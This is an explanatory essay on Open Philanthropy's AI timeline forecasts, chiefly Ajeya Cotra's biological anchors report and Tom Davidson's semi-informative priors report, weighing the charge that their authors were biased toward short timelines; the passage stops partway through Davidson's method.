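# Open Philanthropy's modest AI timeline forecasts and the charge of bias towards short timelines

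## Open Philanthropy, its AI forecasts and the charge against them

Open Philanthropy was a San Francisco grantmaking organisation that funded work on global health, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Between 2016 and 2023 its staff published several forecasts of when AI might become capable enough to transform society. The organisation was by then already spending money on the premise that such AI could arrive within decades. This led to the suspicion that the forecasters already expected AI soon and had built their frameworks to confirm that expectation.

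Two of Open Philanthropy's best-known forecasts fit poorly with the charge of bias towards short timelines. A 2020 report gave an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050, and a 2021 report gave an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036. Critics make different versions of the charge, and whether these modest figures answer it depends on the version.

### How a charity funder came to forecast AI

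Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, after all the forecasts had appeared. In announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and had first supported AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT.

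Open Philanthropy chose its causes by three criteria: importance, neglectedness (how little philanthropic money a problem already attracts) and tractability (how much additional money could help). It first investigated AI briefly in 2015, and in 2016 its co-founder and long-time leader, Holden Karnofsky, made the case for the cause in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He announced a larger "bet" on AI than on any other cause that year, chiefly in senior staff time. He feared catastrophe from misuse of the technology, or from accidents with capable systems that pursue the wrong goals. Few organisations worked on the problem, and most of those had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

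Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation, because the technology might be more than a century away and work on so distant a problem could prove futile. He was persuaded partly by his judgment that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He wrote that if he had thought that chance negligible, he would still have kept the cause as a focus area, but with a lower priority.

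That remark explains why the funder wanted forecasts and why an outsider might distrust them. A forecast that AI would arrive early made a programme that was already under way seem more important.

Open Philanthropy's research staff began serious work on AI timelines around 2020. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the first large report in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), wrote that the funder had asked Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. He thought the organisation's decisions mattered a great deal because it probably held most of the money in AI safety. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session in early 2021, Cotra described the report as a draft she had released the previous September. Her colleague Davidson (2021) said he wrote *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* to inform the funder's efforts to anticipate and influence the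 development of advanced AI.

A funder has reason to make such forecasts. Karnofsky had argued that philanthropy is best at slow, steady support for new fields, and whether that support succeeds depends on how much time remains. But staff made these forecasts for an employer with a stake in the answer. In an October 2024 reading list, Open Philanthropy stated that it had no "institutional view" on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagreed. "Open Philanthropy's timelines" is therefore shorthand for the estimates of particular employees, whose beliefs may differ from the funder's.

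### What the forecasts measure

In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a specified kind of AI arrives. Transformative AI (TAI) is Karnofsky's term for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It describes an effect on the world and leaves open what the software looks like. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes an ability. Davidson uses it to mean one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. A system could meet one definition without meeting the other, so a probability for TAI is not a probability for AGI. A system that did nothing but speed up science might transform the economy without being AGI, and a program that matched every human at a hundred times the wage would be too expensive to count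 as AGI.

The median date of a timeline is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. "Very short timelines" have a median within about ten years of the time of writing. The near-term probability is the chance of arrival within roughly 15 to 20 years. It is usually given for 2036, 20 years after Karnofsky's announcement.

The median is a poor summary of a whole timeline, though people often treat it as one. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might write down the following at the end of 2020.

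| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2036 | 15% | 15% |
| 2037–2050 | 35% | 50% |
| 2051–2100 | 30% | 80% |
| After 2100, or never | 20% | – |

Her median is 2050, thirty years away, but she also gives a 15% probability that the technology arrives within sixteen years, by 2036. If she moved ten percentage points from the first row to the second, her median would still be 2050, but the probability by 2036 would fall to 5%. If she moved fifteen points the other way, that probability would rise to 30%, again with a median of 2050. A funder deciding what to do in the next decade needs to tell these three forecasts apart, and can't do so from the median alone.

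Davidson's central estimate reaches only 20% by 2100, so its median date, if it has one, falls after that year.

### Who makes the charge

No prominent critic appears to have made the strongest form of the charge in print, that Open Philanthropy's staff built their models to produce early dates. Published critics have aimed at a broader target and been more careful about attributing motives.

The fullest statement comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They discuss the probability that AI causes human extinction and do not name Open Philanthropy. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by induction from similar past cases, by deduction from a trustworthy model, or by personal judgment backed by a track record. They find all three inadequate for extinction by AI, because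 no past event is similar enough, no theory is good enough, and nobody can measure skill at predicting such rare events.

In the passage on models, they mention attempts to estimate how much computation AGI would need based on how much the human brain performs. They call the assumptions behind these attempts "far more tenuous than those involved in asteroid modeling". Cotra's report is one such attempt.

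Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that forecasters may be biased. People go into AI research partly because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. The AI safety community is "a bit insular", and in it "the echo chamber can be deafening". Forecasters also overlap with effective altruists, who worry about AI more than most people do. As evidence that prior beliefs matter, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the organisers paid participants to persuade one another and few changed their minds. They suspect that the forecasts largely reflect what people believed when they joined.

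The argument that forecasting skill can't be measured applies poorly to AI timelines. Nobody can score an extinction forecast afterwards, but a forecast of AGI by 2036 will turn out right or wrong, as long as people can agree on what counts as AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones are more achievable, though they warn about vague definitions. They also limit their objection to public policy and allow that forecasts may help "companies and other private decision makers", which would include a private foundation. The argument from selection applies much better to timelines, because it concerns who does the forecasting.

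Two further complaints are familiar from arguments about effective altruism. One is that people working on a cause have an incentive to predict early dates, because early dates make the cause urgent, which brings them money and attention. This can distort a field even if nobody lies. But researchers who remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after inflated promises, had an incentive to favour distant dates as more respectable.

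The other complaint is about weak safeguards in the review process, and it would stand even if every number in the report were sound. A journal's referees are anonymous and can block a paper. When a funder picks the reviewers of its own report, tells the author who they are and publishes their comments, the reviewers have reasons to be tactful and no power to stop publication.

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, argues that Open Philanthropy's forecast dates were too late, while some other critics think they were too early.

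### Four versions of the charge

These complaints are hard to test together because evidence against one may not count against another. It helps to separate them into four claims: tailoring, fitting, selection and guarantee.

The crudest version of the charge is tailoring, the claim that the forecasters shaped their results to give very short timelines. For reports written in 2020 and 2021, that would mean a median around 2030, so a published median decades later counts against the claim. Discretionary choices, the modelling decisions that the evidence left open and the author settled by judgment, also help test it. An author who wanted early dates would tend to make these choices in favour of early dates, so tailoring is hard to believe if several of the important ones pushed the result later.

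A separate charge is that authors fitted their models, adjusting the parameters until the output matched what they or their employer already believed. A late median alone doesn't rule this out, since someone who privately expected TAI around 2050 could fit a model to 2050. The frameworks do allow for fitting. Davidson acknowledged setting several of his weights by intuition. He also wrote that he sometimes used his sense of a reasonable final probability to constrain the inputs, in search of "reflective equilibrium", the philosophers' term for adjusting general principles and particular judgments against each other until they agree.

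That practice can be sound. When an input implies something absurd, the absurdity is a reason to drop the input. Davidson rejects one standard statistical rule largely because it would have given AI researchers even odds of success at their first attempt, which in his set-up means the first year of the field. But an author can also choose inputs to reach a number he likes, and a reader who sees only the finished report will struggle to tell which has happened. Evidence against fitting would have to come from the history of the work. Examples are a record of the author's earlier beliefs that differs from the output, inputs he fixed before running the model, or a change of mind because of the result. A result that hardly moves when a sceptic puts in his own inputs would also count.

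A critic could accept that every author worked honestly and still object to how the authors and reviewers were chosen. If they all came from a group that expected AI soon, they may have shared assumptions that none of them thought to question. According to Davidson's acknowledgements, Cotra, Karnofsky and other colleagues commented on his report, and four people reviewed the full text, including the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joe Halpern. Good evidence against this objection would be that reviewers had no prior sympathy for early dates and that their criticisms changed the numbers.

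Agreement from outsiders would also help. The obvious place to look is surveys of AI experts, which *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets as giving a 25% chance by 2036 and 49% by 2060. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that AI researchers are a self-selected group too. But a belief that comes from a shared background may still be true.

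The guarantee claim is that frameworks of this kind, whoever uses them, will always produce a near-term probability large enough to justify the funder's programme. A modest forecast does not refute this, because the programme never needed a large probability. In 2016 Karnofsky argued that the stakes were high enough to more than make up for having only a 10% chance that the work would matter within 20 years. By the same reasoning, 8% or even 3% might be enough.

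Davidson writes in his report that, in his framework, a probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5% would mainly have to come from an expectation, before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. A critic could object that this builds a floor into the method, though a defender would call it a useful finding about what anyone who gives a very low number must believe.

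The natural test is whether reasonable inputs can produce a probability too small to matter to the funder. This requires a rough threshold for "too small", ideally one the funder named before it saw the results. Karnofsky remarked that a negligible chance would have lowered the cause's priority without removing it. This complicates the test, since it implies that part of the programme did not depend on the near-term probability.

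There are few main estimates to compare with these claims. The figures for Cotra's report follow the interpretation in *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

| Author | Date | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 2016 | At least 10% chance of TAI within 20 years |
| Cotra, biological anchors | 2020 | Median near 2050; 18% chance of TAI by 2036 |
| Davidson, semi-informative priors | 2021 | 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18% |

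Cotra updated her forecast in 2022, moving her dates earlier. In 2023, Davidson examined the related question of how long it will take AI to be able to automate 100% of cognitive tasks once it can readily automate 20%.

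## The biological anchors report and its median near 2050

Ajeya Cotra did most of the work on *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* between about May 2019 and July 2020, according to her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She released the report in September 2020 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. In the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux" and did not yet reflect an institutional view. She also asked readers not to share the report's main charts on social media.

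The report was still a draft in May 2021, when Cotra discussed it with Daniel Filan, host of the AI risk podcast AXRP. She told him she had grown sick of the project. Some people she respected also feared that an official-looking version would spread on Twitter and draw more investment into AI. That fear counts against the idea that Open Philanthropy wanted publicity for early dates, though a funder can want attention from researchers and donors but not from investors.

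Forecasts of this kind were decades old. Cotra traced them to writers such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, who estimated the computing power of the brain and expected human-level AI once a computer that powerful became cheap. Their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030, which she thought too early. A computer able to run the software of a brain is of little use until somebody finds that software. In machine learning, this means training a model, which takes far more computation than running the trained model. Cotra's main addition was an estimate of the computation needed for training, which pushed the dates later.

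Cotra chose biology because she distrusted the obvious alternative, which is to plot what AI could do fifty years ago, twenty years ago and today, and extend the line. People disagree about what to plot, whereas computation has a unit of measurement. She had heard some people argue that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and was therefore a thousand years away. Others told her that machines could already see, hear and use language, so only a few years' work remained to combine these abilities.

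For this report, Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25. She used a stand-in whose cost she could estimate, a single trained model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it. She then asked when some project could afford the computation to train one.

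### From the brain to the cost of training

The calculation starts with how much computation a human brain performs. Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had estimated this at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and Cotra took 10¹⁵ as the central value. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of perhaps one to ten floating-point operations. The brain may also compute elsewhere, for instance inside neurons, but it has about a thousand synapses per neuron, so a neuron would have to do more than a thousand times the work of a synapse to dominate the total. Cotra considered the estimate of brain computation the most important input, since every anchor depends on it in some way.

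She then assumed that a transformative model would have to be ten times the size of the brain, at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The model could do without some human abilities, which might reduce the required computation tenfold. But human designs usually lag behind evolved ones. Cameras had fewer effective pixels than eyes and cost more to make, and solar panels captured energy better than leaves but were far more expensive to manufacture. She judged that this lag would raise the requirement about a hundredfold, so the net increase was tenfold.

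Cotra herself acknowledged that a forecaster in 1960 could have made the same argument about synapses and centred the estimate on the same number. Allowing for decades of algorithmic progress, that forecaster would have expected the requirement in 2020 to be between ten and a thousand times lower than Cotra's estimate. She responded by making her range of model sizes wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would make little difference, but the range does not cover an error of sixty years.

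The next step goes from the size of a model to the cost of training it. A model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numerical values inside it, in response to examples. Theory and measurement both suggested to Cotra that the number of examples needed grows roughly in line with the number of parameters. Her main evidence was a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues of language models with up to a billion parameters. Her brain-sized model would have about 10¹⁵, against roughly 10¹¹ for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released while she was finishing her draft. Astral Codex Ten gives the resulting formula as

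training computation ≈ *H* × 10³⁰ FLOP,

where *H* is the "effective horizon length" in seconds. This is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. When a model predicts the next word of a text, it gets feedback at once. When it plays a ten-minute game of StarCraft and learns only at the end whether it won, the whole game counts as one example and costs correspondingly more. Cotra measured the horizon in "subjective seconds", one subjective second being the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in a second. For reading, that is three or four words.

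The technical reviewers considered the horizon the most contentious part of the analysis. Cotra thought horizons would lengthen as tasks became more realistic. In 2015, researchers trained game-playing systems to optimize for outcomes over roughly the next seven seconds of an Atari game, and by 2020 over about the next five to ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota. But Karnofsky pointed out in *Forecasting transformative AI* that many long tasks break down into short ones. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay one sentence at a time, without training on whole essays. If scientific research breaks down in the same way, training with a short horizon will be enough.

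Cotra did not know which horizon was right, so she used three, one for each neural-network anchor, all with the same brain-sized model. The short horizon runs from one second to a thousand, the medium from a thousand seconds to a million (about 17 minutes to 12 days), and the long from a million seconds to a billion (12 days to 32 years). The middle of the medium range on a logarithmic scale is about 30,000 seconds, or a little over eight hours. Multiplying 30,000 by 10³⁰ gives 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

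For the lifetime anchor, Cotra estimated the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, which she put at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. That is barely more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3, which did not transform the economy. She adjusted the figure upwards, partly because human designs are less efficient than those found in nature, and reached a median of 10²⁸ FLOP.

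For the evolution anchor, she assumed that developers would have to repeat the whole search that produced the human brain. Animals with neurons have existed for over 10¹⁶ seconds, with about 10²⁰ alive at any moment. Most were tiny, so she treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm performing about 10⁵ FLOP per second, which gives a total of about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The genome anchor falls between the two. The human genome is a compact recipe for growing a brain, so developers may only need to find a recipe of similar length, about 750 million bytes, using modern training methods instead of natural selection. Each attempt would need a long horizon, because nobody could judge the recipe until the brain had developed.

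| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
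| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by animals with neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of the above suffices | – | Higher | 10% |

The medians come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, and the weights come from Astral Codex Ten. Epoch AI instead gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, but the three neural-network anchors total 65% in both sources.

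Cotra called the weighting "the most subjective and fraught part" of the exercise. As a check, she gave all six anchors equal weight, then used only the three neural-network anchors. Both gave a chance of transformative AI within 30 years close to her own figure, although equal weights gave quite different results for the first five and ten years. Her colleague David Roodman objected to the mixture on other grounds. In his April 2020 review, later published as *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he mainly criticized the draft's "ecumenical" approach.

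The last row of the table is the probability that every anchor is too low. It falls from 10% to 3% by 2100, as researchers have more time to find other ways forward. A sceptic may think 10% is far too small. The framework assumes that some amount of computation in this enormous range, if available today, would let researchers train a transformative model within a few years. Cotra acknowledged that anyone who gives this assumption only a 10% chance should not get a probability of transformative AI above 10% from the framework for any date this century.

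### When the money meets the requirement

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Meeting the medium-horizon requirement would therefore have cost 300,000 trillion dollars, when the most expensive training runs cost a few million. Cotra forecast three trends that would close the gap.

Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit. Cheaper hardware would halve the price of computation every two and a half years, until it had fallen about a millionfold. Cotra also expected developers to spend more, with the cost of the largest training run rising to $1 billion by 2025 and then doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

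In a simplified version of the medium-horizon calculation, the compute requirement halves every two years until it reaches a floor of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, a thousandth of its starting value. This takes ten halvings, so the requirement reaches the floor in 2040.

| Year | Computation required (FLOP) | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Computation affordable (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10³³ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ |
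| 2030 | 9 × 10³² | 2 × 10¹⁸ | $6 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| 2035 | 2 × 10³² | 6 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 2040 | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | $180 billion | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 2043 | 3 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10¹⁹ | $510 billion | 3 × 10³¹ |

In 2025, the required training compute is over ten million times the affordable amount. By 2035 it is about 800 times, and in 2043 the two are equal. One training run then costs about half a trillion dollars, below the roughly $800 billion at which Cotra expected spending to level off.

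Cotra's own curves were smoother than the example's. Algorithmic progress slowed gradually as it approached its limit, which would make the crossing somewhat later. She also treated each anchor's requirement as a wide range, while the example uses only the middle value. For each year, her model calculates how much of each range would be affordable and takes a weighted average of the results. The three trends, however, have only a single forecast value for each year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research thought this made the model overconfident.

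### Three medians for one forecast

The model gives a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Epoch AI and Astral Codex Ten give the median as 2052. In the 2021 interview, Cotra said the model gave 2053 and she had rounded it to 2050. Epoch AI explains that a round number avoids suggesting too much precision. Karnofsky's summary gives "~50%" by 2055. These are all versions of one forecast, and they differ by very little compared with its uncertainty, which spans a 10% chance before 2031 and over 20% after 2100.

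The discrepancy in the near-term probability matters more. Looking back in 2022, Cotra gave the report's figure for 2036 as roughly 15%. The spreadsheet she had open during the interview with Filan showed about 20%, and the essay *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* used 18%. The lower figure at least fits the report, in which Cotra expected the model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, because obstacles such as regulation could hold developers back even after the computation became affordable. For dates far in the future, she expected it to underestimate the chance, because researchers would probably have found another way to build it by then.

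The warning is necessary because the forecast estimates when someone could afford to train a transformative AI system, and transformative AI could arrive before or after that date. The estimate would be too late if several specialised systems together transformed the economy before anyone could afford to train a single general one. It would be too early if a developer could pay for the computation but lacked the training data or the simulated environments for a system to practise in. Cotra thought the errors in the two directions roughly cancelled, and she used the result as a central estimate.

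### Choices that moved the date later

Algorithmic progress gives the clearest evidence against tailoring. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the performance of AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a halving every 16 months. They also reported that the running time of commercial software for a class of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months over 21 years. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra, told her that Katja Grace's older study of six fields was consistent with halving times between 13 and 36 months.

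Cotra lengthened the halving time to between two and three years. She argued, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, that researchers in these studies had narrow tasks and clear benchmarks to optimise, while nobody can directly optimise the training of a transformative model that does not yet exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement before the computation required to train it fell by half. She admitted "massive room for judgment" and expected some readers to prefer an adjustment in the other direction. She had thought less about this part of her forecasting model than about the other three main parts.

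Her choice was in the slower half of the range Christiano had given her. At one halving every 16 months, the requirement would fall about 4,000-fold between 2020 and 2036, compared with 256-fold at one every two years and only about 40-fold at one every three years. An author looking for early dates could have kept the 16-month figure and cited a published study for it. Later measurements showed algorithms improving even faster than that.

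The limits on algorithmic progress also made the date later, and Cotra said she had "basically nothing to go on" when she set them. Such limits can matter as much as the speed of progress. In the worked example, if the requirement halved every 16 months, it would reach its floor by 2033, but the budget would not reach that floor until 2043. Without a floor, the budget would meet the requirement around 2039. Cotra, however, thought her own limits had little effect before 2050, because her smoother curves levelled off only after about 2060.

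Cotra also made a less visible adjustment based on economics. She reasoned that if anyone could have trained a transformative model for a million dollars in 2020, somebody probably would have. She therefore assigned much less probability to training costs that low, and shrank the adjustment as the cost rose, down to nothing at $30 billion. She estimated that trusting markets less and expecting AI's commercial value to arrive suddenly would have moved her dates at least five years earlier, and perhaps ten. People who expected transformative AI within about five years complained that she was ruling out their view in advance, and she conceded that she "sort of" was, though not absolutely.

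For similar reasons, Cotra raised the lifetime anchor's requirement ten-thousandfold and then gave it a weight of only 5%. Machine-learning systems had always needed far more experience than people to learn the same task, and she did not believe arguments that this would soon change.

Cotra wrote in the report that several of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers regarded her probabilities as low-end estimates, partly because they gave more weight to the anchors that required less computation. Karnofsky reported that some reviewers expected the most important tasks to need shorter horizons than she had assumed, and he agreed that this part of the report erred on the side of caution. Critics who allege selection are right to suspect that the advisers included people who expected AI soon, but Cotra published later dates than theirs.

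### Choices that moved it earlier

Her hardware forecast, by contrast, assumed that progress would speed up. The price of computation had recently been halving only every three to four years, according to Astral Codex Ten, but Cotra had heard good things about forthcoming chips and assumed a return to the long-term trend of two and a half years. In the worked example, a halving time of three and a half years would delay the crossing from 2043 to about 2050, because spending would reach its ceiling first and the remaining progress would have to come from the slow fall in prices.

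Cotra's spending forecast was bolder. It allowed a single training run to cost up to 1% of American GDP, about twice the share the Manhattan Project took at its height. Critics told her both that this ceiling was absurdly high and that it was too low, since transformative AI would be worth far more than a trillion dollars to whoever built it. Using her spreadsheet during the interview with Filan, she found that if spending doubled every year, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 would rise from 20% to 25%. If developers were already willing to spend $100 billion instead of $1 billion, the chance within five years would rise from 3% to 10%. Raising the ceiling from 1% of GDP to 10% mainly affected later decades, because spending would not reach even the lower ceiling within 15 years.

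The report also assumed that AI would arrive as soon as a project could afford to train it, which made the date too early if data or engineering would cause a delay. Filan suggested that a project might be able to pay for an enormous training run and then have to wait decades for the computers to finish it. Cotra replied that developers can usually shorten a run by processing huge numbers of examples in parallel, but she was less sure that this would work for the evolution anchor and the longest horizons. She had not examined the matter closely, because Open Philanthropy cared most about the chance that AI would come soon, and long delays would mainly affect the late part of the distribution.

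Cotra's judgement calls therefore moved the date in both directions, and some of the largest made it later. This is hard to reconcile with tailoring, but it is weaker evidence against fitting. Before the report existed, Open Philanthropy already assumed at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and Cotra told Filan that she and her colleagues had suspected this was right. In 2022 she wrote that the report's results had been close to her overall view when she published it, though her own probabilities had moved around those figures a good deal.

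### How much rests on a few trends

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist thought the report's elaborate structure hid the fact that its forecast rested mostly on the assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the cost of computation, would continue. If it does, almost any amount of computation eventually becomes affordable, even enough to rerun evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten, nostalgebraist added that the forecast also relied on algorithmic progress, the subject Cotra had studied least. Cotra had openly admitted this, but nostalgebraist objected that she had "spent time on the wrong things".

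Cotra's tests support part of the objection. Weighting the anchors equally hardly changed the 30-year probability, whereas removing algorithmic progress cut the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from about 20% to 12%, and by 2100 from nearly 80% to 60%. The anchors span so many orders of magnitude that the high and low ones largely offset each other in the middle of the distribution. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the estimates.

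But in the worked example, growth in spending matters more than Moore's Law. In 2020 a developer spending $1 million could buy about 10²³ FLOP, while the medium horizon required 3 × 10³⁴, a gap of about eleven and a half orders of magnitude. By 2043, better algorithms have closed three of these and cheaper hardware a little under three. Developers close the remaining five and a half or so by spending 500,000 times more money. Hardware becomes decisive only for the anchors that take longest to afford, because by then spending has reached its ceiling and can grow only as fast as the economy. So nostalgebraist was right that the median date depends mainly on a few trends, but wrong about which of them matters most.

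In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander changed several inputs at once. He altered the weights of the anchors, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth of Cotra's, lowered economic growth from 3% to 2% and slowed the fall in hardware prices. In the other direction, he sped up algorithmic progress to a halving every year and a half. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. He took this to mean the result was fairly stable, but some of the changes pushed in opposite directions, so the test shows little about the effect of any one of them. He was uneasy that, although most of the inputs were guesses, four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, a date many other forecasters also favoured.

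In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended the method by accepting much of the criticism. He agreed that nobody was likely to build transformative AI through one gigantic exercise in trial and error. He expected companies to develop many narrow systems, earn money from them, collect data and gradually broaden what they could do. He also agreed that computation was probably not the only major obstacle. He therefore rejected a comparison with climate models, in which scientists try to include every major factor and arrive at a best guess, whereas Cotra's model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter.

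Karnofsky thought the projections could still help rule out extreme positions. Cotra projected that by about 2060 developers could afford some of the largest training runs anyone can imagine needing, using models ten times the size of the brain on tasks that take an enormous amount of computation to attempt even once. Researchers would also have had forty years to improve their algorithms and collect data. Karnofsky argued that anyone who still thought transformative AI very unlikely by then should explain what would hold it back. His argument requires only that the route whose cost Cotra estimated would work, even if someone finds a cheaper one and gets there sooner.

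The main dispute is over that last condition. Many sceptics doubt that any amount of training with methods like those of 2020 would produce human-level reasoning. Karnofsky thought they might be right but would not bet on it. He said earlier critics had made similar claims without identifying in advance which tasks AI would fail at. He also argued that sceptics had to show that AI needed a breakthrough researchers could not achieve in several decades, even with plentiful money and computation. Yudkowsky rejected the same assumption for a different reason. He expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant and thought its dates were too late.

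Disagreement about the inputs does not necessarily count against the framework. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* who expected AI earlier than Cotra did pointed out that a reader who thinks data is the real bottleneck can still use her model, by assuming much higher requirements and replacing the forecast of algorithmic progress with one for data collection. Because the framework is this flexible, it does little by itself to determine the date, which depends on the inputs each user chooses.

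Karnofsky's bounding argument is also much stronger for 2060 than for 2036, the date that mattered most to Open Philanthropy's decisions. He acknowledged that if long-horizon tasks were essential, it was hard to see how anyone could afford the training by 2036. In the worked example, even medium-horizon training is unaffordable by then. Most of Cotra's 15% must therefore come from the lifetime anchor and the low ends of the other ranges. She had lowered the probability of those possibilities, while some of her advisers wanted to give them more weight.

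## The semi-informative priors report and its 8% by 2036

Cotra's forecast depends on a theory of how developers could build transformative AI and what it would cost them. In March 2021, six months after she released it, her colleague Tom Davidson published a forecast that uses no such theory.

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year a workshop at Dartmouth launched AI as a field. Once a year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computation they use and whether anyone has built AGI. Up to the start of 2021, the answer to the last question has always been no. Davidson asks how likely this person should think it is that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036. He chose that year so that readers could compare his answer with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate for the next twenty years.

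The recluse has never heard of a chess program or a language model, and so can't judge how close the field has come. Davidson excluded the opinions of AI researchers, and even the observation that the systems of 2021 were too limited for AGI to arrive by 2023. He took an outside view, based on how long ambitious research projects usually take. He made one exception in a footnote, which lets the recluse know that AI became a serious science and kept AGI among its central aims. Nobody could have been sure of that in 1956, so knowing it makes AGI look more likely than it would have looked to a real observer then.

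### A ready-made method that gives 20%

Statisticians have an old method for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace explained it with the sunrise. Suppose you know only that the sun has risen on each of *N* days. If you treat each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of a sunrise, and initially consider all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, the probability of a sunrise tomorrow is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). You can get the same answer by adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of days on which the sun rose.

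For AGI, the trials are years of research and the unbroken record is one of failure. Between 1956 and 2020 there were 64 failed years, so the chance of failing again in 2021 is 65/66. If that year fails too, the chance for the next is 66/67, and so on. The chance of failing in all sixteen years to the end of 2036 is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The chance that AGI arrives in that period is therefore 1 − 65/81, or about 20%.

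An author who wanted an early date could have stopped at Laplace's rule. It is famous and appears to need very little judgment, and people on the Effective Altruism Forum had already applied it informally to AGI. It also gives a higher probability by 2036 than the roughly 15% in Cotra's report.

Davidson rejected this rule because it implies that the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 should have given themselves a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The first figure is one half because the rule treats every probability of success between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Anyone who knew that ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year would have started much lower, and their estimate would still be lower than the rule's after 64 years of failure. The result also depends on how one divides up time, even though that changes nothing about AI. With trials of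 two years, the chance of success in the first decade falls from 91% to 83%, and with trials of a month it rises to 99%.

### Four inputs instead of one rule

Davidson kept Laplace's arithmetic but let the user choose four inputs that the rule had fixed. The first is the probability of success on the first trial, which Laplace set at one half. The second is the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. The other two are the date when counting starts and the definition of a trial. A prior is a probability held before looking at more specific evidence, and Davidson calls it semi-informative when common sense and comparable cases have guided these choices.

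If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, then after *n* failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*).

With one virtual success, the terms cancel as they did for Laplace, and the chance of success within the next *m* trials is

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

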